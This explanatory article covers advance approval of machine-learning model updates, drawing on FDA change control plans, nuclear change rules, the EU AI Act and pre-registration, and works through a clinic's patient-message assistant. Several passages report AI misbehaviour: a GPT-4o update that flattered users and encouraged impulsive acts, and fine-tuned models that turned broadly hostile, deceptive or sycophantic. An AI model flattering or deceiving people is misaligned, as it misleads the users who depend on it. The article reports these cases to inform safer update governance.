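# Authorising a machine-learning model update before it happens

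## What it means to approve an update in advance

Organisations often change the machine-learning systems they run by retraining a model on newer data, rewriting its instructions or connecting it to a new tool. Advance approval means deciding on such a change before anyone makes it. Someone with the power to refuse, such as a regulator, a hospital's safety committee or the head of a product team, agrees in writing to what the new version should do, how much its behaviour may change, how the old version will be restored if needed, and when the permission ends. Medical-device regulators and software engineers have approved changes this way for some time. This is harder with machine-learning systems because nobody can fully predict what a change to one will do.

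### Policies and the ways to change them

A policy is a rule that maps situations to actions or answers. A language model's policy is determined by its weights, which are billions of numbers, and by its system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation), the tools it can call, any stored memory, and settings such as how long it reasons before answering. An update is any change to these parts that can change what the system does. The version in use is the incumbent, and the proposed replacement is the candidate.

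Some updates change the model's weights. Retraining fits the model again, usually to newer or larger data. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, each pairing a prompt with a good answer. Reinforcement learning uses no example answers. As OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. A reward signal may reflect whether an answer is correct or whether users clicked the thumbs-up.

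Other updates don't change the weights but can still make a system worse. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which affected the weights. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning. Once a conversation had sat idle for an hour, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after that. A new line in the system prompt had also limited the length of answers. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with that line. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop from that line. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three changes.

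Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that people approve a particular combination of model, memory, tools and instructions. If any of these changes, the old approval can end up applying to a system that nobody evaluated, though not every change requires a new approval.

### An example: sorting patient messages

Suppose a group of clinics uses an assistant that reads patients' messages, marks each as urgent or routine, and drafts a reply. It handles 200,000 messages a month, of which 2 per cent, or 4,000, are urgent. The current model misses 4 per cent of the urgent messages, so 160 a month end up in the routine queue.

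The team is satisfied with the sorting but finds the replies stiff and hard to follow, so it wants to retrain the assistant to write better ones. The assistant uses the same weights for both tasks, so the retraining could also affect the sorting. If it doubled the misses from 160 to 320, the extra 160 would be 0.08 per cent of the month's messages, and accuracy over all messages would barely change.

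### Why a model update is not a software patch

A programmer reviewing a software patch can read the changed lines and, with some effort, work out what else in the program depends on them. Reviewers can still miss errors. The Claude Code bug was in ordinary code, and it got past human and automated reviews and several layers of tests. But retraining a model changes a great many numbers by small amounts, and no reviewer can tell from those numbers what the candidate model will now write to a patient with chest pain. People have to run the model and examine its output to find out what the update did.

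Teams that rent a model from a provider also lose control over when it changes. A software library behaves the same for years once a team has fixed the version it uses. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, reports that providers of hosted models retire versions within twelve to eighteen months of general release and do not always announce what they have changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a 2023 measurement of GPT-4 in which the share of generated code that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 per cent in three months, with no change of version. The drop does not necessarily mean that the model had become worse at programming, since a line of explanation around the code is enough to stop it running, but it still caused failures for customers whose software fed the output straight into another program.

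The harder problem is that training for one behaviour can alter others. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave no such answers to those questions. Neither did models trained on secure code, or models trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for insecure code.

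Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, repeated the exercise with eight openly available models and thirteen training sets. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Models with nearly the same overall score could differ substantially in which behaviours had changed. They trained each model only once on each set, so some of the differences may be chance, but the result is a reason not to trust a single number to summarise what an update did.

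Both groups chose training material likely to do harm, which a clinic would not do. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the patient-message team's case. The researchers took 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations, told a model to rewrite each one in a warmer tone without changing the content or facts, and fine-tuned five language models on the result. Errors on a set of medical questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except for the smallest, which did worse on general knowledge. When the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, accuracy mostly held or improved, which suggests that the warmth caused the errors,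 rather than fine-tuning itself. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

The gap between warm and original models averaged 7.4 points across all the question sets, and widened to 11.9 when the message also expressed sadness. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that commercial developers may train with more care, and that messages mixing feelings with factual questions may be rare in practice. Such messages are probably common in a clinic's inbox. None of these results measures how well a model sorts urgent messages from routine ones, so the 8.6 points do not predict how the model in the example would perform. They are still a reason to test the sorting when an update is meant to change only the tone.

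### Two kinds of drift

Data drift, one of two problems that engineers call "drift", is change in the inputs or the world while the model stays the same. For example, a new drug comes into use, patients describe side effects that no training message mentioned, and an unchanged assistant begins to miss urgent cases more often. Retraining can help, but doing it at the wrong moment can make things worse. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats retraining as one of three responses, along with warning a person and restoring an older version. One hypothesis behind its experiments is that, when the incoming data are corrupt, restoring the older version avoids losses that always retraining would cause.

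Behavioural drift is change in what the system does because someone updated it. Chishti and colleagues reserve the term for unintended changes that can break what an application relies on. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, has a more neutral measure, the share of requests that two consecutive versions handle differently:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

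Here $x$ is a request from the population $\mathcal{D}$, and $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ produces for it, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. For the clinics, the outcome would be "urgent" or "routine". In practice, a team estimates the share on a fixed set of test requests. A value above zero isn't necessarily a failure, since the candidate may have corrected old mistakes, but someone should inspect the messages whose outcomes changed. The measure doesn't capture changes within an outcome, so $D$ would stay at zero even if the team rewrote every reply, as long as no message changed queue.

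### Before training, before release, after the fact

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished learning from updating in its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. The paper contrasts "locked" algorithms, which give the same result for the same input every time, with adaptive ones, which change through a defined learning process. An adaptive algorithm first learns how to change its behaviour, and the update happens later, when the new version goes into use. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a system that forecasts pharmaceutical sales, applies the same separation. Retraining produces a candidate that never replaces the existing model automatically, and the record of its promotion includes who approved it and on what conditions.

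An organisation can decide on an update at three points: before training, before release, or after release. Before training, the approver judges a plan without knowing how the training will turn out, but nobody can adjust the standard to fit a result they haven't seen. A laboratory can also approve a long training run in stages. Before release, the approver has a candidate to test, which gives far better evidence. By then, however, the team has spent its money and wants to ship, and it can still argue about what the tests mean. After release, the evidence is best because it comes from real use, but users have already experienced any harm the update caused.

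OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT shows how a decision just before release can go wrong. The new version did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although the company's written principles discouraged it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and launched the update. Within days it was clear that the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts, and the company withdrew it.

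With advance approval, the approver sets the conditions before training starts, and the candidate goes into use only if it meets them. This alone would not have prevented OpenAI's problem, because someone would still have had to think of testing for flattery. But it would have settled beforehand how much weight to give a tester's unease. OpenAI instead had to decide that when the candidate was already finished and popular.

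### The four parts of an advance approval

The target behaviour is a written statement of what the candidate should do better and what it must not do worse. It prevents a team from deciding what success means after seeing the results, and from accepting a loss in one place for an improvement in another. For the clinics, it would require clearer replies and also set a limit on missed urgent messages, even though nobody plans to change the sorting. OpenAI had its principles in writing and still missed the problem, so each thing the statement forbids needs a test.

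People can only list the harms they think of. A change budget, also called a drift bound, limits how far a model's behaviour may move in total, so it covers side effects that nobody listed. It also stops a series of small changes from adding up to a large one that nobody approved. This kind of accumulation may have caused the problem with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone made the model sycophantic when combined.

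Rollback means restoring an earlier version together with everything it needs to work as before. Rehearsing it lets a company check that the old version still runs before an emergency. *Phorecaster365* points out that a model file alone cannot reproduce the earlier service, which also depended on matching data definitions and calibration. Rollback takes time even when the old version is available. OpenAI's full rollback took around 24 hours, and in a day the clinics' assistant would handle some 6,700 messages, about 130 of them urgent. Rollback can also fail. In simulated trials of *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a scheme for upgrading agents that control physical equipment, rollback succeeded in 79.6 per cent of attempts after the experimenters disturbed the system with sensor noise, delays and shifted inputs.

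Expiry is the date or event that ends the approval unless someone renews it on new evidence. It addresses data drift, which can make a sound approval outdated even when the model hasn't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) builds this idea into software by reducing an agent's extra permissions when the evidence behind them expires, stops applying or is challenged by contrary evidence.

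Few schemes combine all four parts. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that keep changing after release, governance that links an update's admission to its scope, activation and rollback "remains thin". One reason is that the parts come from different fields. Device regulators worked out how to describe a change beforehand. In a 2019 paper, the FDA already asked for performance objectives and a protocol for altering the algorithm, and it now authorises predetermined change control plans together with devices. Clinical statisticians developed ways to state how large a loss is acceptable, operators of software services learned to keep the old version ready, and security engineers have long issued permissions that expire. A scheme from one field tends to cover the other parts only briefly. Chishti and colleagues, who write as software engineers, specify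 contracts, test categories and release gates with numerical thresholds, but mention the return to a fallback in only two words, in a list of possible responses.

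## Sorting changes: what an earlier approval can cover

A system in daily use changes too often for every change to get a full review. In one month the clinics might correct a phone number in the assistant's standing instructions, retrain the model and give it access to the appointment book. For each change, someone has to decide whether an existing approval covers it or it needs a new one. If the sorting rule is too loose, untested behaviour reaches patients under an old approval. If it is too strict, reviewers spend their time on minor corrections and the team puts off needed repairs.

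### Sorting rules in three other fields

Many IT departments sort changes according to ITIL, a widely used collection of practices for running computer services. A standard change is a familiar, low-risk job with a written procedure, such as renewing a security certificate. A manager authorises the procedure once, and staff then repeat it without asking again. A normal change goes to a person or board whose seniority matches the risk, and they assess it before work starts. An emergency change, such as closing a security hole that attackers are already using, can't wait that long, so a smaller group decides quickly and leaves part of the testing and paperwork until afterwards.

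An organisation can approve standard changes in advance because repeating the procedure gives nearly the same result each time. Retraining applies the same procedure to new data and produces a different model. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a proposal for documenting fine-tuned models, therefore treats a retrained system's declared accuracy as a property of the training recipe, because the accuracy of one saved model does not establish the accuracy of the next. An organisation can still authorise a recipe in advance, but it has to attach tests that every new model must pass.

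The US rule for nuclear power plants, 10 CFR 50.59, sorts changes by their effect on safety. Each plant has a safety analysis report that describes its equipment, its procedures and the accidents its designers considered. The operator may depart from that description without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), provided the change leaves the licence's technical specifications alone and meets none of eight conditions. Four of the conditions concern "more than a minimal increase" in risk: in the frequency or the consequences of an accident already analysed, or in the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in safety equipment. The operator also needs a licence amendment if the change would

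- make possible an accident of a new type,
- make possible a malfunction with a new result,
- exceed or alter a design limit on the barriers that hold in radioactive material, or
- depart from the methods of calculation behind the safety analysis.

The conditions on new accidents and on methods apply well to machine learning. Giving the clinics' assistant access to the appointment book would make a new kind of accident possible, because the assistant could then cancel a patient's visit. That change needs a decision even if the assistant sorts messages as well as before. The condition on methods would apply if a team left the model alone but replaced the test set or the grader, after which old and new scores are no longer comparable.

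Medicines regulators have a procedure closer to advance approval of a particular change. It is set out in ICH Q12, a 2019 guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. A company that plans to move production to another factory, for example, writes a protocol naming the studies it will run and the results it must obtain, and the regulator approves it. If the results later meet the criteria, the company can report the move through a lighter procedure than it would otherwise need. If they don't, the company cannot use the protocol to go ahead.

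### How the FDA arrived at change control plans

The predetermined change control plan (PCCP) applies the same idea to medical devices. To sell a device in the United States, a company usually needs the FDA's authorisation, and needs it again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The riskiest devices go through premarket approval. Many others go through 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. A third route, De Novo, is for new types of device outside the highest risk class.

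In its 2019 discussion paper, the FDA expected many changes to machine-learning software to involve retraining or a new model architecture, which would require premarket review under its existing rules. A device that learned continually could hardly operate under those rules. The agency sorted the likely changes into three groups (performance, inputs and intended use) and proposed letting manufacturers specify some of them in advance. It warned that it might need new statutory authority to do this fully.

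Congress gave the FDA authority to approve planned changes in advance in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, which isn't limited to AI, a manufacturer needs no supplement or new 510(k) for a change consistent with a plan that the FDA has approved or cleared. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that, for an approved device, this holds only if the device remains safe and effective. The FDA may also require labelling, performance standards for changes under the plan, and notification if the device doesn't work as intended.

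The FDA then gave detailed advice for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), published as a draft in April 2023 and in final form in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that the final version differed little from the draft, and that the most noteworthy change was to the title, which was broadened from machine learning to all AI. The FDA issued another edition under the same title in August 2025. Its summary lists the same three parts of a plan, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe a decision flowchart and example scenarios like those of 2024.

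The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the statute and regulations. However, the plan has legal force once the FDA authorises it.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make and the performance it expects from each. In the 2024 edition the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate, so "improve the model" would not qualify. The description should say how often the manufacturer expects to update the model, whether software will install updates automatically or people will take part in the decision, and whether every device gets the same update or, for example, each hospital gets a version fitted to its own patients. The agency will consider plans for fully automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and suggests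 that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go.

The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will carry out each change, under four headings:

- **Data management:** where new data will come from, how clinicians or others will establish the correct answers, and how the manufacturer will keep test data away from the people developing the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the system may change, what will trigger retraining, and how the manufacturer will limit overfitting (learning the quirks of the training data).
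- **Performance evaluation:** the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria, all fixed beforehand.
- **Update procedures:** how the new version will reach users, what the manufacturer will tell them about it, and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

The plan should include a table linking each change to the methods that apply to it, so that a reviewer can see whether any change lacks a test. Performance evaluation also has to cover functions that the changes might affect unintentionally.

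In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. It compares the device after each change with the unmodified device, considers how one change might affect another, and describes the cumulative effect of making them all. The FDA is asking for a forecast, since the manufacturer writes the assessment before any of the new versions exist. The manufacturer can reason about how two changes might interact but can't yet measure the interaction.

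The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and must reach a favourable decision on every listed change before it can authorise the plan. If the agency and the manufacturer can't resolve a problem with the plan, the agency may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. Changing the plan later will generally require a new submission.

### Which changes qualify

The FDA lists three types of change that an earlier approval may cover. A manufacturer can improve measured performance by retraining on new data from the same intended population and the same type of signal. It can extend the device to new sources of input, such as another make of scanner, or make limited additions to the inputs. It can also make certain changes to how the device is used, such as tuning it for a subgroup of its existing patients once enough data are available.

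This is narrower than the agency's first proposal, in 2019, whose intended-use group included extending software from adults to children, or from detecting one cancer to detecting another. The guidance now requires every change to stay within the device's intended use and, in general, within its indications for use, meaning the condition and the patients the device is for. The FDA set the limit on indications because it would find most changes to them difficult to assess in advance.

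The guidance illustrates the boundary with hypothetical devices, each with an authorised plan:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software for primary-care staff | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a stated minimum | Reading images from a thermal camera, or letting patients use the software themselves |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Retraining to catch more misplaced tubes, or accepting images from more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |
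| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, with a different standard for the correct answer |
| Software that assists with shoulder ultrasound | Retraining to detect abnormalities more accurately | Claiming better performance in one group of children |

A change can perform well and still fall outside the plan. In the X-ray example, the software detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes, but the manufacturer needs a new submission because nobody reviewed that use or the methods for testing it. The ultrasound device was already authorised for children, but its plan didn't include the proposed claim about a particular group of them.

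### One example worked through

Another of the FDA's examples is intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. The plan requires a statistically significant reduction in false alarms. It also limits the loss of sensitivity, the share of unstable patients that the software catches, to a small amount called the non-inferiority margin.

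The guidance leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original software catches 92 per cent of unstable patients and the margin is 2 percentage points. The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on data that the developers have not seen. It must show, allowing for chance in the test, that the new version catches at least 90 per cent. A measured 91 per cent isn't necessarily enough, because a small test could give that figure when the true one was 88. If the new version meets both criteria, the manufacturer doesn't need to make a new submission, but it updates the labelling, tells users and files the records.

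When the manufacturer retrains again a year later, it still compares the new version with the original device, so the floor stays at 90 per cent. If it compared each version only with the previous one, a version at 90 per cent would lower the floor to 88, and the next could lower it to 86. The FDA recommends testing against both the original and the latest version. Testing against the latest version can reveal an update that stays above the original floor but loses most of an earlier improvement.

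In a second scenario, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but the plan contained no methods for testing such predictions. The manufacturer must therefore make a new submission, even though the model got better.

### When a manufacturer departs from the plan

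The FDA regards it as a deviation when a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its plan. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains for exactly the patients named in the plan, but has to use a different standard for determining the correct answer. The plan covered the change but not this method, so the update needs a new submission.

A device sold after a deviation would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the agency could seek seizure or an injunction. Deciding not to make a planned change, or submitting it for ordinary review instead, is not a deviation. The agency "strongly" encourages manufacturers to talk to it if they think a deviation is insignificant.

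If a new version fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the result and not release the version. However, the manufacturer may test again if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable if, say, a file of test images was corrupt, but the manufacturer conducts the investigation, and a team that wants to release a model has a motive to find a fault in the test.

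### How many devices have plans

Most AI devices still have no plan. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that over 1,247 AI devices had FDA authorisation by mid-2025, up from fewer than 100 in 2018. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent, had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, and 17 came from US manufacturers.

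Patryk Dabek of the Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues studied devices from 2023 to 2025 and also found that most manufacturers don't use the plans. They called this a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Low uptake doesn't show that the plans work badly, because a company has little need for one if it rarely retrains its model, and can't write one if it can't yet say what it will change.

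Outsiders can learn only part of what a plan contains. The FDA recommends that public summaries cover the planned changes, the test methods and the performance required, but manufacturers may withhold trade secrets. Many summaries also omit more basic information, with only 77 of the 168 for 2024 giving any details of patients' sex, race or ethnicity. Readers of the rest have little basis for judging whether the data represented the people who will use the device.

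Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, along with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes a version retrained under that plan. This version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The company also had to show that results for patient subgroups were not unacceptably worse than in the previous version.

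The overall targets stay fixed however often the company updates Fibresolve, but the subgroup check, as described, compares each update with the previous version. A small group of patients could therefore lose a little accuracy with each update, and these losses could add up without any single update failing.

### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act, which covers many sectors, contains a similar exception. The provider of a high-risk system must take it through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

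Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The wording most clearly fits a system that adapts while in use. A company that retrains a model in-house and releases a new fixed version might have to rely on the definition in Article 3(23) instead, and argue that it had planned the change from the start.

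*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the description needs. It adds that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's separate medical device regulation, so a manufacturer may have to judge the same update against two tests. In the United States, one agency handles both questions. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) attributes this difference to the US practice of leaving such decisions to sector-specific agencies.

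The European rule can affect customers too. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* explains that under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If the clinics bought such a system and fine-tuned it beyond what the vendor had planned, they could take on the vendor's legal duties. The vendor would have to tell them, where relevant, about known limitations and ways the system fails.

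None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as machinery or medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A provider that wants to use the exception therefore still has time to write its planned changes into the first assessment, but has no decisions under the rule to learn from.

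### How changes escape review

A threshold applied to each update separately can allow small changes to add up to a large one. Suppose the clinics allowed any update that raised the share of missed urgent messages by no more than a quarter of a percentage point. Twelve monthly updates could raise that share from 4 to 7 per cent, or from 160 missed messages a month to 280, without any of them going to the safety committee.

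Nuclear operators have a partial answer. Under NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000, an increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident is minimal only if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the current dose and the regulatory limit. Each change leaves a smaller gap for the next. If the gap starts at $m_0$ and every change uses its full allowance, the gap after $n$ changes is

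$$m_n = m_0 \times 0.9^n$$

The dose never reaches the limit, but seven changes use up just over half of the gap and 22 use up about 90 per cent. For many accidents, the guidance adds a lower ceiling that stops the series sooner. The operator still has to recalculate from the current figure each time, which requires a record of the earlier changes.

The FDA's comparison with the original device gives stronger protection, but only for changes that belong in a plan. Manufacturers make smaller changes without submitting anything beforehand. They must document these changes in their own quality systems, and for devices with premarket approval they also report them periodically to the agency. The FDA might not learn of a series of small changes to a 510(k) device until the manufacturer applies for something else. Even then, the agency doesn't intend to re-review changes already made under a plan.

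A competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA originally cleared, without any changes made under the plan. Otherwise, one company's unreviewed updates could become the standard for another's device. But once the FDA has cleared the modified version in a later submission, that version can serve as a predicate.

All of these schemes also leave the first sorting decision to the organisation that wants the change. The device manufacturer decides whether its update fits the plan, and the nuclear operator decides whether an increase is minimal. This makes sense because these organisations know their systems best, and a regulator that sorted every change would be doing much of the work the sorting was meant to save. But the organisations also bear the cost and delay of a fresh review, so in close cases they are likely to decide that the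 earlier approval covers the change.

Southern California Edison treated the replacement of steam generators at its San Onofre nuclear plant as a change it could make under 10 CFR 50.59, and sought licence amendments only for related technical specifications. It installed the new generators in 2010 and 2011. In January 2012 a tube in one leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in thousands of tubes. The company permanently closed the plant in 2013. The case shows how much can depend on an operator's decision about its own change. It doesn't prove that wrong sorting caused the failure, because a full review might also have missed the design fault.

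People can also sort changes wrongly in good faith. Few teams would have asked a senior board to review Anthropic's one-line instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short. Sorting changes by the part of the system they modify would put every such instruction in the lowest class. It is safer to sort them by what they could do to the output, and to have someone outside the team re-sort a sample of the changes that went through without review. If that person regularly disagrees with the team, the classes need rewriting.

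Emergency routes go wrong more gradually. If a normal change takes ten days to approve and an emergency one takes two hours, teams will start to label ordinary changes as emergencies. US nuclear rules keep this route narrow. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), an operator may depart from its licence in an emergency only when the action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety, and no adequate action within the licence is immediately apparent. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure. Missing a release date would not qualify. An organisation can also track the share of its changes that go through as emergencies. It should investigate a rising share, which may mean that the system is breaking more often or that the normal route has become too slow.

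### Three changes to the patient-message assistant

The clinics want to retrain the assistant every three months on recent messages to counter data drift. This can be a standard change, but only after the safety committee has approved a plan for it. The plan would name the clinics that supply the messages, the training method, and the sorting and reply tests that each new version must pass. A version that failed a test would not be used. If a children's clinic joined the group, the plan would no longer cover the retraining, because the new clinic's messages would come from a different population.

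Retraining the assistant to write clearer replies is a normal change, so no earlier approval covers it. The experiments on warmth by Ibrahim and colleagues give a specific reason to worry about side effects. The team also has to decide who judges clarity. It might use another language model, since people can't read thousands of test replies quickly. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) says that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no standard for validating such judges. It proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a model judge selected under a plan. The clinics could follow that proposal by having nurses who took no part in the training check a sample of the replies.

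Suppose a manufacturer recalls a blood-pressure drug on a Friday evening because some tablets contain the wrong dose. The clinics want to add a line to the assistant's instructions telling it to mark as urgent every message that mentions the drug. Waiting for the committee could harm patients, so this is an emergency change, and the doctor on call can approve it after a quick test on old messages. But if one message in a hundred mentions the drug, the line would send about 67 more messages a day to an urgent queue that should hold about 130, and a patient with chest pain might wait longer for an answer. The doctor should set the line to lapse after a few days, which gives the committee time to review it as a normal change and decide whether to keep it.

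## Writing down the target behaviour and fixing the tests

The clinics' safety committee has to decide whether the team may retrain the assistant to write clearer replies. Suppose it approves "better replies, with no harm to the sorting" and specifies nothing more. After training, the team finds that the new replies are friendlier but no easier to follow, and that the model misses slightly more of the urgent messages than before. Having spent two months on the work, the team might in good faith report the friendliness as the improvement and treat the extra misses as noise. Scientists face the same temptation, and many now write down what they will measure and how they will measure it before they see any results.

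### Pre-registration in science

*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) defines pre-registration as committing to the steps of an analysis without knowing its outcome, usually by posting the plan to an independent registry. Its example is a researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five outcomes, and afterwards decides that the one showing a benefit was the most relevant. The researcher may be sincere, because people who know a result tend to think they expected it.

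Choosing the outcome afterwards also undermines the statistics. If a treatment does nothing, a single test at the usual 5 per cent level still shows an effect one time in twenty. With five independent outcomes, the chance that at least one shows an effect is about 23 per cent. Readers can correct for this if they know how many tests the researcher ran, but they can't correct for decisions that depended on the data, such as which patients to exclude. Fixing the plan beforehand prevents the data from influencing those decisions.

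*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded US trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when investigators had to declare that outcome in advance. Twelve of those 25 had a significant positive result on some other cardiovascular measure, which the investigators might once have presented as the main one. The comparison doesn't prove that pre-registration caused the fall, since other things changed around 2000, including the supply of promising heart drugs.

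A vague plan does little to prevent selective reporting. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly 16,000 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals. They found no evidence that registering a study reduced the selective use of results, but they did find evidence of a reduction where researchers had also filed a detailed analysis plan. Someone also has to compare the plan with the final report. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample of pre-registered studies in which 70 per cent of the published papers left out at least one outcome.

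*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that valid statistical inference doesn't require pre-registration, and that pre-registration can even harm it. That may be right for a careful analyst with no stake in the answer. But the clinics' committee is dealing with a team that wants to release its model, and the committee can't see most of the choices the team made.

### How a team can tune a test

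A team testing a language model has even more of these choices than a medical researcher and can try them all in an afternoon. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) gave models two tasks with known answers. One task was to judge what share of a set of peer reviews a machine had written. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the researchers took the true share to be zero. They tried eleven combinations of prompt and settings, and some combinations produced a false finding.

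Their remedy is to fix the whole procedure and then run it on the next suitable model released, so nobody can have tuned the procedure to that model. In about 73 per cent of cases on each task, a combination that had produced a false finding on one model failed to do so on the next. They also pre-registered a test of their protocol, in which six of seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on the first eligible model released afterwards.

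The clinics have the same problem if they use a language model to judge which replies are clearer. The team could reword the judge's instructions a few times and find a version that happens to favour the candidate. The record therefore has to contain the judge's exact model, prompt and settings, a definition of a valid answer, and a rule for invalid ones. Thomas and colleagues also recommend stating in advance what share of invalid answers would lead the researcher to abandon the model.

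A team can also train many candidates and submit the one with the best score. That score is usually partly luck, so it overstates how well the candidate will do on new data. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured the size of this effect on five collections of prediction tasks. Under a rule that accepted every update that improved the validation score, between 12.5 and 25.6 per cent of the accepted updates performed no better than the old model, or worse, on data set aside from the start. Small gains were the least reliable. Among updates that gained half a percentage point or less, 38 to 64 per cent were false improvements, compared with at most 4 per cent of those that gained more than two points.

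Sunaryono's alternative rule is to choose an update using one part of the data, test it on another, and accept it only if the gain exceeds a fixed margin after allowing for chance. At most 1.7 per cent of the updates accepted under this rule were false improvements. He tested conventional classifiers, so the percentages may not apply to language models, but choosing whichever of many candidates scored highest by chance would inflate language models' scores too. The clinics' record should state how many candidates the team may train and how it will choose the one it submits.

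### A record for the patient-message assistant

The record begins with the reason for the update. It must define "clearer" in a way that two nurses could agree on, for example that a patient can tell from the reply what to do next and by when. The committee and the team then agree on the tests. The figures below are examples of what they might choose, except for the 1-point margin and the 2,000 urgent messages.

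| Behaviour | Test | Condition for release, at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer replies (the intended gain) | 500 pairs of replies, one from each version; nurses choose the clearer without knowing which version wrote it | Nurses prefer the candidate's reply in more than 55 per cent of pairs |
| Missed urgent messages | 2,000 urgent messages, sorted by both versions | The share missed rises by less than 1 percentage point |
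| Routine messages marked urgent | 20,000 routine messages, sorted by both versions | The share marked urgent rises by less than 0.2 points |
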